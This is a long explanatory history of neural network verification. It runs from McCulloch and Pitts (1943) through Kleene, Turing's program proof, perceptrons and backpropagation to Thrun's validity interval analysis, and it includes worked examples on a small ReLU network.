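# The history of neural network verification, from the McCulloch-Pitts neuron of 1943 to the research boom after 2017

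## What it means to verify a neural network

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a network's outputs satisfy a stated rule for every input in a given range, or to find an input for which they don't. It is a branch of formal verification, the part of computer science in which researchers prove properties of programs and circuits. In ordinary testing, by contrast, engineers run the network on only a sample of inputs and check its outputs. Researchers have mostly verified image classifiers and small networks that steer machines or recommend actions for them.

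The study of neural networks and program verification are about equally old. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces both to Alan Turing, who in 1948 proposed learning machines built from simple neuron-like units and in 1949 proved by hand that a short program for computing factorials always stops with the right answer. McCulloch and Pitts (1943) had already described nerve cells in the language of logic in *A logical calculus of the ideas immanent in nervous activity*. According to Albarghouthi, almost nothing connected the two fields until very recently.

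### Neurons, layers and ReLU

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function, the activation function. Most verification work concerns one activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

So ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. The bend at zero lets a large enough network approximate any continuous function. Without it, a stack of weighted sums would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network could compute only linear functions.

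Neurons stand in layers, each taking the outputs of the layer before it. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer i computes

z_i = σ_i(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i)

where W_i is the table of that layer's weights, b_i the list of its biases, σ_i its activation function and z_0 the input x. The layers in sequence make up one function, N. If the network is a classifier, N(x) is a list of scores, one for each class, and the network's decision is the class with the highest score.

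A training procedure sets a neural network's weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit a set of examples. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes, among the test problems, an image classifier with 138 million weights. An engineer could read every one and still not know how the network will respond to a new picture. But the weights don't change after training, so the trained network is a fixed mathematical function, which makes it possible to prove properties of its behavior.

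Here is one small enough to work through on paper. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2

All the weights are 1 or −1, the biases are zero, and the output neuron adds its inputs. The rule to verify is y ≤ 2.5. At the point (1, 1), the first hidden neuron gives 2 and the second gives 0, so y = 2. At (1, 0), both give 1, and y is again 2. At (−0.5, 0.25), both sums are negative, so both neurons give 0 and y = 0. All three points satisfy the rule, and verification means determining whether all the other points do too.

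### The verification problem

A property, or specification, has two halves: a condition φ on the inputs and a condition ψ that the outputs must then meet. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, define the task as proving that

for every x: if x meets φ, then N(x) meets ψ

or producing a counterexample, an input that meets φ and whose output breaks ψ. The formula is true exactly when no counterexample exists, and verifiers generally work on it in that second form. They look for a counterexample, and a proof is a demonstration that the search cannot succeed. In the example, φ is the square of points with both inputs between −1 and 1, and ψ is y ≤ 2.5. Had the limit been 1.5, the point (1, 1) would be a counterexample and a single evaluation would have closed the case. Refuting a property takes one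 point. Proving it means accounting for infinitely many.

VNN-LIB, the file format of the yearly competition, also follows the second form, so a file describes a counterexample to the property. This tends to confuse newcomers. For the example network, the file would contain four limits on the inputs and the condition that y is greater than 2.5. A verifier reports that the property is true by returning "unsat" (for unsatisfiable). In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) complain that users must negate the property by hand, and that a one-line mathematical requirement can fill a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB because each pixel of an image needs its own limits.

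A verifier returns one of three answers: "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "holds" when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound.

Useful incomplete verifiers give up some precision for speed. They compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly others. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, show the loss of precision using the same weights and input range as the example network, but without the ReLUs. The two sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −2 and 2. Their total is exactly 2·x1, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a method that treats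 the two sums as independent misses the cancellation and computes a range from −4 to 4. Such a method cannot confirm that the total stays below 2.5, although it does, and should return "unknown". Some tools return "violated" instead, because their computed set extends beyond the permitted one. Under Liu and colleagues' definitions, such a tool is incomplete but still sound.

People put up with this because complete verification can take too long. Each ReLU either passes its sum or blocks it, so the example network has at most four combinations of on and off. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n, and in the worst case the number of cases a complete verifier must check grows exponentially with n, so it may not finish in the time available. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions about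 six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that verifiers often treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, although computers round numbers as they calculate. A proof that is correct for the mathematical function can therefore be wrong about the software that implements it.

### Why more tests do not add up to a proof

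The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1972), in *The Humble Programmer*, made the general point about software: testing can show that a program has bugs and is no way to show that it has none. With neural networks it is easy to see why. Suppose someone tests the example network on a fine grid, with each input running from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01. That is 201 values for each input and 40,401 tests, and all of them pass. Now add three more hidden neurons, so that the output gains the term

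5000 × [ReLU(x1 − 0.304) − 2·ReLU(x1 − 0.305) + ReLU(x1 − 0.306)]

This term is zero unless x1 lies between 0.304 and 0.306, and at 0.305 it equals 5. The altered network gives the same answer as the original on all 40,401 tests but violates the property by a wide margin. A finer grid would detect this spike, but a narrower one could still fall between the grid points. The test results therefore cannot distinguish a network that satisfies the property from one that doesn't.

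A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so in principle one could verify a network by trying every input. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* recounts that Dijkstra accepted this as a proof for any function with a finite set of inputs. In practice, there are too many inputs to try. The common 32-bit format has slightly more than two billion numbers between −1 and 1, so even the example network has about 4.5 × 10^18 possible inputs, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need over 140 years. For a small grey image of 784 pixels, letting each pixel stay the same or move one shade up or down allows about 10^374 different images.

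Brix and colleagues note that a property may not hold even if an attack program searches for a counterexample and finds none. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, spreads sample points evenly over the input range and uses an optimiser to push towards the most extreme outputs. It returns "holds" if even those stay within the limit. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Ladner and colleagues counted 204 of them in the main track and list only two incorrect or unsupported results for the tool. Unproven answers of this kind are therefore often right, which may be good enough for some purposes.

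### What can be written down as a property

The formula needs a φ and a ψ that a computer can check, but much of what people want from a network does not come in that form. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that calling a network correct requires a formal specification. Specifying that a network recognises cats correctly would take a mathematical definition of the set of images that show a cat, and nobody has one. Albarghouthi observes that this is the whole reason for using deep learning on such tasks. A program that implemented the definition would itself be a cat recogniser, and a better one than the network. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) raises the same problem for translation, email drafting and content recommendation, and cites a conjecture that many tasks have no formal description shorter than a million lines of code.

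The inputs are also hard to define. A cat recogniser should work on realistic photographs, but there is usually no precise definition of a realistic photograph. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the common workaround is to take small regions around images already in the training set.

This leads to local robustness, the property that researchers have studied most. Take one image c that a person has labelled with class t, and choose a small number ε. The property is then:

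for every x: if |x_i − c_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then N(x)_t > N(x)_j for every other class j

In words, no change that moves each pixel by at most ε can change the network's decision. The formula extends one human judgement about one picture to that picture's near neighbours, so it needs no definition of a cat. Cordeiro and colleagues instead define robustness as a limit δ on how far the outputs may move. A network can satisfy one version and violate the other, because the scores may shift by more than δ without changing the winner, or by less than δ and still change it if the top scores are nearly tied.

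Robustness is a limited guarantee. A network that labeled every image "cat" would be robust, because its decision would never change, but it would be useless.

Safety limits are the other large group of properties that fit the formula, and they suit networks whose inputs have a physical meaning, such as distances, angles or speeds. Albarghouthi gives the example of a robot controller that should not output "right" when there is an obstacle to the robot's right. If y in the example network is the speed of a robot arm in metres per second, y ≤ 2.5 is also a safety limit. Some properties compare two runs or two networks. One form in *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* requires the decision to stay the same whenever certain inputs agree, whatever the other inputs are. This could express the requirement that a loan decision ignore the applicant's sex. Another form requires two networks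 to make the same decision on every input in a set, which is useful when replacing a large network with a smaller one.

Someone has to choose these rules, and Albarghouthi and others think this is harder than the verification itself. Choosing them for an aircraft system takes a specialist in collision avoidance, who may still leave out a case. The proof will not reveal the omission, because it covers only the property that somebody wrote down.

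### Turning points, 1943 to 2026

Most of the dates for individual verifiers and bounding methods come from the bibliographies of *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026).

| Year | Turning point |
|---|---|
| 1943 | McCulloch and Pitts describe networks of neurons in formal logic |
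| 1951 | Stephen Kleene analyses what such networks can recognise (in print 1956) |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularise training by backpropagation |
| 1990s and 2000s | Engineers look for ways to certify networks in safety-critical systems |
| 2010 | Pulina and Tacchella publish the first automatic verifier |
| 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues report adversarial examples |
| 2017 | Katz and colleagues publish Reluplex; Ehlers and Huang and colleagues publish other verifiers |
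| 2018 | Gehr and colleagues publish AI2; Bunel and colleagues apply branch and bound |
| 2019 | DeepPoly, a bounding method, and Marabou, a verifier, appear |
| 2020 | The yearly competition, VNN-COMP, begins; Jia and Rinard exploit rounding errors in verified networks |
| 2021 | β-CROWN appears; α,β-CROWN wins its first competition |
| 2022 | Isac and colleagues make a verifier produce checkable proofs |
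| 2024 | Marabou 2.0 appears |
| May 2026 | Roy and colleagues give the VNN-LIB format a formal definition |
| July 2026 | α,β-CROWN wins the seventh VNN-COMP; vibecheck, built with the AI coding tool Claude Code, comes second |

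## The McCulloch-Pitts neuron of 1943 and networks that could be analysed by logic

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts devised the first artificial neural networks as a theory of the brain. McCulloch was a neurophysiologist and professor of psychiatry in Chicago, and Pitts was a largely self-taught logician of about twenty. Physiologists already knew that a nerve cell sends either a full impulse or none. A statement in logic is likewise either true or false, so McCulloch and Pitts treated "this neuron fires now" as a statement and a network of neurons as a set of statements that depend on one another.

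### The neuron

They made five assumptions:

1. A neuron fires fully or not at all.
2. It needs a fixed number of active excitatory inputs at the same moment, its threshold.
3. The only delay that matters occurs where one neuron meets the next, and it lasts one time step.
4. A single active inhibitory input stops the neuron from firing, however many excitatory inputs are active.
5. The connections never change.

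If x_i(t) is 1 when neuron i fires at time t and 0 when it doesn't, the rule is:

x_i(t+1) = 1 if at least θ_i excitatory inputs fire at time t and no inhibitory input does; otherwise x_i(t+1) = 0

Here θ_i is the threshold. With two excitatory inputs, a threshold of 2 makes the neuron an "and" and a threshold of 1 makes it an "or". With one excitatory input, one inhibitory input and a threshold of 1, the neuron computes "x1 and not x2". The model has no adjustable weights, but one neuron can have several synapses on another, which works like a whole-number weight.

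McCulloch and Pitts knew that they were simplifying. For example, experiments had not yet shown whether inhibition blocks a neuron outright or only raises its threshold. They proved that for any net that follows one of these rules, some net that follows the other gives the same results, perhaps a few steps later.

### From nets to formulas and back

McCulloch and Pitts set out to calculate the behavior of any given net, and to find a net with a specified behavior where one exists. They solved both problems for nets without loops.

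Each neuron in a net has a logical formula stating which of its inputs must have fired one step earlier for it to fire. To calculate when a chosen neuron fires, we start with its formula and replace each neuron in it with that neuron's own formula, until only the net's inputs remain. This process always ends if the net has no loops, and the resulting formula is true exactly when the chosen neuron fires.

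In the reverse direction, a net can realise a formula only if the formula is false whenever all its parts are false, because a neuron with a threshold of at least 1 cannot fire when nothing has fired before it. This rules out even "not x". *The McCulloch-Pitts Neuron (1943)*, an online textbook chapter, removes the restriction by adding an input that is always on, and describes the networks as able to compute any function of binary inputs. Without the extra input, they can compute only 8 of the 16 functions of two inputs.

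Exclusive-or is one of the eight. It is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and no single neuron of this kind can compute it. Each input would have to be able to fire the neuron alone, so both would have to be excitatory, and then the two together would fire it as well. Three neurons are enough:

- a has excitatory input x1, inhibitory input x2 and threshold 1
- b has excitatory input x2, inhibitory input x1 and threshold 1
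- y has excitatory inputs a and b and threshold 1

Substituting the formulas for a and b into the formula for y gives

y(t+2) = [x1(t) and not x2(t)] or [x2(t) and not x1(t)]

| x1 at time t | x2 at time t | a at t+1 | b at t+1 | y at t+2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The input condition φ allows any pair of zeros and ones, and the output condition ψ requires y to be 1 exactly when the inputs differ. The table lists every allowed pair, and the last column meets ψ in every row, so the table is a complete proof. It also covers input sequences of any length, because y depends only on the inputs two steps earlier.

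The same method would work on the example network from the previous section if its inputs could only be 0 or 1. The four outputs would be 0, 1, 2 and 2, all below the limit of 2.5. But its inputs can be any numbers between −1 and 1, so a table cannot list them all.

McCulloch and Pitts' own worked example concerns an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a feeling of heat, while longer contact produces only a feeling of cold. They wrote this as two formulas, one for a neuron H that signals heat and one for a neuron C that signals cold:

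H(t) = hot(t−1) or [cold(t−3) and not cold(t−2)]

C(t) = cold(t−1) and cold(t−2)

Here "hot" and "cold" are receptors in the skin. They then built a net from the formulas step by step, so the net is certain to match the formulas. It is less certain that the formulas match the description in words. Suppose the cold receptor fires at times 0 and 1 and then stops, and the hot receptor never fires:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
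|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold receptor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (feeling of cold) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H (feeling of heat) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The net signals cold at time 2 and heat at time 4, after the object has gone. If longer contact should produce only cold throughout, this is a counterexample, and adding "and not cold(t−4)" inside the square brackets would remove it. McCulloch and Pitts also write of "no preliminary warmth", and if they meant only that, the net is correct. Under either reading, the 1943 theory already contained everything needed to check a net against a requirement.

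### Kleene and the number of states

Nets with loops are harder to analyse. An impulse can go round a loop indefinitely, so what a neuron does now may depend on something that happened arbitrarily long ago. McCulloch and Pitts covered such nets in a part of their paper that even specialists found difficult. The American logician Stephen Kleene worked on the problem in the summer of 1951 for RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, Kleene (1951) calls that part of the paper "obscure" and starts again independently. According to *McCulloch and Pitts' neural logical calculus*, Kleene adds in the version printed in 1956 that an apparent counterexample to one of the results had put him off trying to decipher the rest.

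Kleene counted the possible states of a net. Each neuron is either firing or quiet, so a net with k input neurons and n inner neurons, which receive signals from other neurons, has 2^(n+k) states. The present state of the whole net determines which inner neurons fire next. Every McCulloch-Pitts net is therefore a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them.

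A net with a single loop shows why this helps. Let neuron m have threshold 1, two excitatory inputs (an input neuron called "set" and m itself) and one inhibitory input called "reset":

m(t+1) = [set(t) or m(t)] and not reset(t)

Once "set" has fired, m keeps re-exciting itself until "reset" fires, so it works as a one-bit memory. With one inner neuron and two inputs, the net has 2^3 = 8 states. In the four where "reset" fires, m is quiet at the next step, so a reset always works. In the three where "reset" is quiet and "set", m or both fire, m fires at the next step, so the memory lasts until the next reset. Checking these seven states proves both properties for input sequences of any length.

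The same method works for any such net in principle. It starts from the initial state, lists every state that can follow it, then every state that can follow those, and stops when no new states appear. The list proves that two particular neurons never fire together if it contains no state in which both fire.

The list of states can be too long to go through. Thirty inner neurons have up to 2^30 states, or about 1.07 billion. Leaving aside the different inputs, a computer that handled a billion states a second would need about a second for thirty neurons and more than 36 years for sixty. With 300 neurons, there are more possible states than atoms in the observable universe.

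Kleene asked which patterns of past inputs a net can recognise, and did not propose this check. He proved that finite automata recognise exactly the patterns that one can build from fixed-length patterns by allowing alternatives, joining patterns end to end, and repeating them any number of times. Computer scientists now write such patterns as regular expressions, and the result bears Kleene's name (Leung, 2010, *Regular Languages and Finite Automata*). McCulloch-Pitts nets can recognise all of these patterns, so they can do whatever any other finite digital machine can do.

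Kleene also left open a question closer to verification, which was whether a general procedure could decide if two descriptions of a pattern are equivalent. Such a procedure exists. It turns each description into an automaton, runs the two side by side and looks for a reachable pair of states that give different answers. The search must end because both automata have finitely many states. Rabin and Scott, whose 1959 paper became the standard treatment of finite automata, list nerve nets among the first definitions of the idea. In the 1980s, other computer scientists turned the exhaustive search of states into model checking, a practical way to verify circuits and protocols.

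### Turing's proof of a program

Research on proving programs correct began separately from research on neural networks, although Alan Turing worked on both. In his 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, he called his learning machines "unorganised machines" and, according to Albarghouthi, compared them with the cortex of an infant. He did not try to prove that a trained machine would behave correctly.

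Turing's proof was about an ordinary program. He presented it in a talk called *Checking a Large Routine* at the conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer in Cambridge. The Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8* dates the talk to 24 June 1949, and Leroy's *How can we reason about software?* (2021) reproduces most of the text. Turing began with the example of a long addition. Someone who sees only the numbers and the final total must check the whole sum at one sitting, because of the carries. If the column totals are also written down, the checker can take the columns one by one. Turing wanted programmers to supply the equivalent of column totals by writing down what should be true at various points in a program.

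His example computes n factorial, n! = 1 × 2 × … × n, on a machine that multiplies by repeated addition. It uses two loops, one inside the other:

- Start with u = 1 and r = 1.
- While r is less than n, copy u into v, add v to u exactly r times, and then increase r by 1.

The proof must show that u = r! at the beginning of each round. This is true at the start, since 1! = 1. Within a round, v stays equal to r!, and after s additions u = (s + 1) × r!. After r additions, u = (r + 1) × r!, which is (r + 1)!. The program then increases r by 1, so u = r! is true again. When r reaches n, the program stops with u = n!. Each step needs only a line of algebra, and together the steps cover every n. The memory neuron m needed the same kind of argument, which shows that a statement is true after one step and that each further step keeps it true.

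That leaves the possibility that the program never stops. Turing defined a number that goes down with every step:

2^80 × (n − r) + 2^40 × (r − s) + k

The first part tracks the rounds still to come, the second tracks the additions left in the current round, and k, a number from 0 to 6, marks the position in the routine. A whole number that starts above zero cannot decrease forever without passing zero, so the program must stop. Turing noted that a suitable choice of this number would also give an upper limit on the running time.

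Turing's proof had gaps. He remarked that the answer must be less than 2^40 but then ignored this condition, which restricts the program to n ≤ 14. Lockwood Morris and Cliff Jones, who published a corrected text in 1984, also noticed that the proof depends on the inequality r ≤ n, which Turing's table omits. They noted that the program appears to work for n = 0, although the proof doesn't cover that case. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* gives a version for the modern proof tool Why3 that states the inequality and allows n = 0.

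Turing's talk had little influence. Robert Floyd arrived at the same idea in 1967 and credited its origins to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn rather than Turing. Floyd also suggested that a computer could do much of the checking. Two years later Tony Hoare introduced a notation for a program together with a condition that is true before it runs and a condition that must be true afterwards if it finishes. Replacing the program with a network gives the verification problem, with φ as the first condition and ψ as the second.

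### Learned weights

Neural network research had meanwhile moved away from nets that people designed by hand. McCulloch and Pitts had considered only one kind of learning, in which a synapse switches on permanently once two neurons have fired together. They proved that a net with fixed connections and loops could imitate a net that learned this way. Logic could therefore still describe such nets, and Kleene could still count their states, since each changeable synapse only doubles the number of states its neuron can have.

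In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, whose neurons have adjustable weights. When a neuron outputs 0 for an example and the right answer is 1, the basic training rule adds the inputs to the weights. When it outputs 1 and the right answer is 0, the rule subtracts them. Training continues until there are no more errors. Nobody chooses the final weights or writes down the function they should compute. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, thinks this is why research on programming languages and research on machine learning grew apart. Machine learning was for tasks where people had examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm. Turing could prove his program correct because n! has a mathematical definition, but Rosenblatt had no comparable definition of the patterns a perceptron was supposed to recognise.

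The best-known theorem about perceptrons is the convergence theorem, which concerns training. Suppose that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly with a margin of at least γ, and that no example, treated as a vector, is longer than R. The training rule then makes at most (R/γ)² corrections, which is 100 if R is 1 and γ is 0.1. Afterwards the perceptron classifies all the training examples correctly. This would amount to verification if the examples included every possible input, but learning is meant to work from a small sample, and the theorem gives no guarantee for inputs outside it.

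Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied the limits of perceptrons in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Exclusive-or is the simplest example. Suppose that a neuron with weights w1 and w2 fires when w1·x1 + w2·x2 ≥ θ. To compute exclusive-or it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- 0 < θ, so that it stays quiet at (0, 0)
- w1 ≥ θ, so that it fires at (1, 0)
- w2 ≥ θ, so that it fires at (0, 1)
- w1 + w2 < θ, so that it stays quiet at (1, 1)

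The two middle conditions give w1 + w2 ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition. So no weights work, whether a person or a training procedure chooses them. Minsky and Papert generalised this to parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs are on. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of the feature detectors that feed its output neuron examines all the inputs.

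Minsky and Papert's result has the form "for every choice of weights, some input gives the wrong answer". It is about a whole class of networks, whereas verification concerns one network with particular weights. Knowing that a single neuron cannot compute exclusive-or does not help decide whether a given three-neuron network does. Larger networks did not have the limits Minsky and Papert had found, and from 1986 backpropagation made them practical to train, but the resulting weights were no easier to reason about.

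In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that, for networks with loops, some of the difficulty cannot be removed. They studied neurons whose output can be any fraction between 0 and 1. The activation function σ(z) equals z within that range, 0 below it and 1 above it, so σ(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). Such a neuron can store a whole list of bits as a base-4 fraction, using the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. The list "1, 0" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. The first bit is σ(4 × 13/16 − 2) = σ(1.25) = 1. Removing it gives 4 × 13/16 − 3 = 1/4, the code for the remaining list, "0".

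Two such lists can represent the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that networks with loops and rational weights can simulate every Turing machine, and that one network of 886 neurons can carry out any computation that a computer can. McCulloch and Pitts had noted in 1943 that their nets would need an external tape to do this. Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that the question of whether a given neuron will ever fire is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every network of this kind.

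The result does not rule out today's neural network verification. It assumes numbers with unlimited precision, whereas a network running on a real computer has finitely many states. Most verified networks also have no loops, so they stop after a fixed number of operations. For such networks with ReLU units, verifying properties made up of linear inequalities is always decidable, though it can take exponentially long. The theorem dates from the 1990s, so it also cannot explain why so few people had tried to verify networks in the decades before.

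### Whether verification began in 1943

The 1943 paper can be called the start of neural network verification only in hindsight. McCulloch and Pitts wanted to explain how a brain could reason, and the consequences they drew were for psychology, psychiatry and the theory of knowledge. In *(Physio)logical Circuits*, a study of the paper's origins, the historian Abraham finds that scientists and historians usually treat it as a landmark of cybernetics and cognitive science. *McCulloch and Pitts' neural logical calculus* traces finite-state machines and artificial neural networks back to it, but not verification. Albarghouthi also starts his account with Turing rather than with McCulloch and Pitts.

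The best argument for starting this history in 1943 is McCulloch and Pitts's method for turning a net into a formula. Albarghouthi describes a large family of modern verifiers that start in a similar way, by translating the network into a system of constraints that a solver then tries to satisfy. McCulloch and Pitts also posed the general problem of calculating what any given net will do. Their solution for nets without loops does not rely on sampling, so a property can be tested by comparing two formulas.

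McCulloch and Pitts never checked whether an existing net, made by some other process, obeyed a rule that someone else had chosen. They had no reason to, because they built their nets to fit formulas. The question became pressing only when people began training networks instead of designing them. The historical connection between the 1943 nets and today's neural network verifiers is also weak. Komendantskaya describes these verifiers as variants of established proof-search methods, which came out of research on logic and programs. If the 1943 nets contributed to those methods, it was mainly through Kleene's automata.

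## Safety-critical networks from the 1990s to the first automatic verifier of 2010

Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, made it practical to train networks with hidden layers. Rosenblatt's rule had compared a neuron's output with the right answer, but nobody knows the right answer for a hidden neuron. Backpropagation calculates how much the final error would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller. Take a network with one hidden layer and the output

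y = c_1·σ(z_1) + … + c_m·σ(z_m) + d

where z_j is the weighted sum in hidden neuron j. If the right answer is t and the error is (y − t)², the weight between input x_i and hidden neuron j affects the error at the rate

2(y − t) · c_j · σ′(z_j) · x_i

The training program works out these factors from the output back towards the inputs, hence the name. One of them, σ′, is the slope of the activation function. A McCulloch-Pitts neuron jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its slope gives no hint about which way to move a weight. Researchers therefore used a smooth S-shaped curve, usually the logistic function or sigmoid:

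σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, approaches 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and has a slope of at most 1/4. A neuron's output could now be any number between 0 and 1, so the truth tables of 1943 no longer applied.

### Statistical guarantees

Trained networks soon did practical work. Mitchell (1997) describes ALVINN, a network that steered a vehicle on public highways at up to 70 miles per hour. It took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels as input and learned by imitating a human driver for about five minutes. Other networks read handwritten digits, recognised speech and helped to diagnose disease.

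Machine learning researchers mostly answered the question of trust with statistics. Suppose we draw n test inputs at random from the same source as the inputs that the network will meet in use. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ error rate on the tests + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 tests and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1.5 percentage points. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had proved related bounds that need only the training data, with a penalty that grows with the flexibility of the model. Their theory led to the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Its training problem has a single best solution, whereas backpropagation can get stuck in a poor one. From the mid-1990s, many researchers turned to support vector machines instead of neural networks.

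These bounds limit how often a model errs but do not identify the inputs it gets wrong. The altered example network from the first section, with its hidden spike, violates y ≤ 2.5 on roughly one random input in 1,500. Ten thousand random tests would almost certainly find the spike, but if it were a million times narrower, they would almost certainly miss it. Very rare failures require an impractical number of tests. To show with 99% confidence that an error rate is below one in a billion, the usual order of magnitude for catastrophic failures in civil aviation, engineers would need about 4.6 billion random tests without an error. The tests must also resemble real use. Warren Sarle writes in his guide to neural networks that good generalisation typically requires, among other conditions, that new cases resemble the training cases, and that these conditions are not sufficient.

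Regulated industries stayed cautious. Fischer (1997) wrote a thesis at Aston University on safety cases for neural networks, drawing on the experience of a project manager at Lloyd's Register. A safety case is the structured argument engineers use to justify a safety-critical system. Fischer left out networks with loops because they "raise notoriously difficult problems". Researchers who surveyed the verification literature in 2003 concluded that neural networks "do not fit into the current paradigms of software development and certification", according to the decomposition.al blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016).

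### Thrun's validity intervals

Sebastian Thrun, then at the University of Bonn, found a way to prove statements about a trained network's outputs while trying to translate networks into if-then rules. Critics complained that people could not understand trained networks, and several researchers were attempting such translations, usually neuron by neuron, which works badly when no single neuron stands for anything recognisable. Thrun analysed the network as a whole and accepted a rule only if he could prove that the network obeyed it. He set out the method in May 1993 in a technical report, *Extracting Provably Correct Rules from Artificial Neural Networks*, and later in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*.

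The method builds on interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If input x_k lies between l_k and u_k, the weighted sum z = w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n + b lies between

b + Σ (w_k·l_k for positive weights, w_k·u_k for negative ones)

and

b + Σ (w_k·u_k for positive weights, w_k·l_k for negative ones)

Because the activation function never decreases, we can apply it to the two ends of the range and continue with the next layer. In the example network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This range is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5, because it includes the case h1 = h2 = 2, which cannot occur because it requires x1 = 2, outside the input range.

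Thrun's validity interval analysis also works backwards. To check a rule, it assumes that the rule is false and adds this assumption to the known ranges. For each layer of weights, the ranges form a set of linear inequalities. Linear programming, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum under such inequalities, then tightens the limits one at a time. The process repeats through all the layers in both directions, and the ranges never widen. If no values are left, no counterexample exists and the rule holds.

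Thrun's networks had sigmoids, but the method works for ReLUs too. For the example network, we assume that y lies between 2.5 and 4:

| Pass | h1 and h2 must be at least | so x1 lies in | and x2 lies in | so h1 and h2 are at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 | [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 | [1, 1] | [0, 0] | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 | impossible | impossible | |

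In the first pass, x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5 give x1 ≥ 0.5, and since x1 is at most 1, x2 must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. In the third pass, each hidden neuron would have to reach 1.5, but neither can exceed 1. This contradiction shows that the assumption was false, so y ≤ 2.5 holds for every input in the square. Maire (2000) proved in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis* that the refinement needs a single run for one layer of weights and converges at an exponential rate on average for several layers. Individual cases can still be slow. For the example network, proving y ≤ 2.01 takes about a hundred passes because each pass lowers the upper limit by only 0.01.

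The method is sound but incomplete, as the first section defines those terms. Linear programming treats each layer of weights separately and loses some of the connections between layers, so the ranges may stop shrinking before they reveal a contradiction. Thrun knew that the method could therefore fail to prove some correct rules. He also described a search that starts with the whole input range and splits any part for which the proof fails. With splitting, even plain interval arithmetic is enough for the example. If we divide the square into 16 smaller squares with sides of 0.5, it gives an upper bound of at most 2.5 in each.

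Thrun tested the method on a model of a Mitsubishi robot arm with five joints, mounted on a table. He trained a network with five hidden neurons on 8,192 examples to predict where the tip of the arm would be. A position was safe if the tip stayed above the table. Starting from random arm positions, the program enlarged each one into a box of positions for as long as it could prove that the network classified the entire box in the same way. One of the resulting rules was

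if α2 ≤ 90.5° and α3 ≤ 27.3°, then safe

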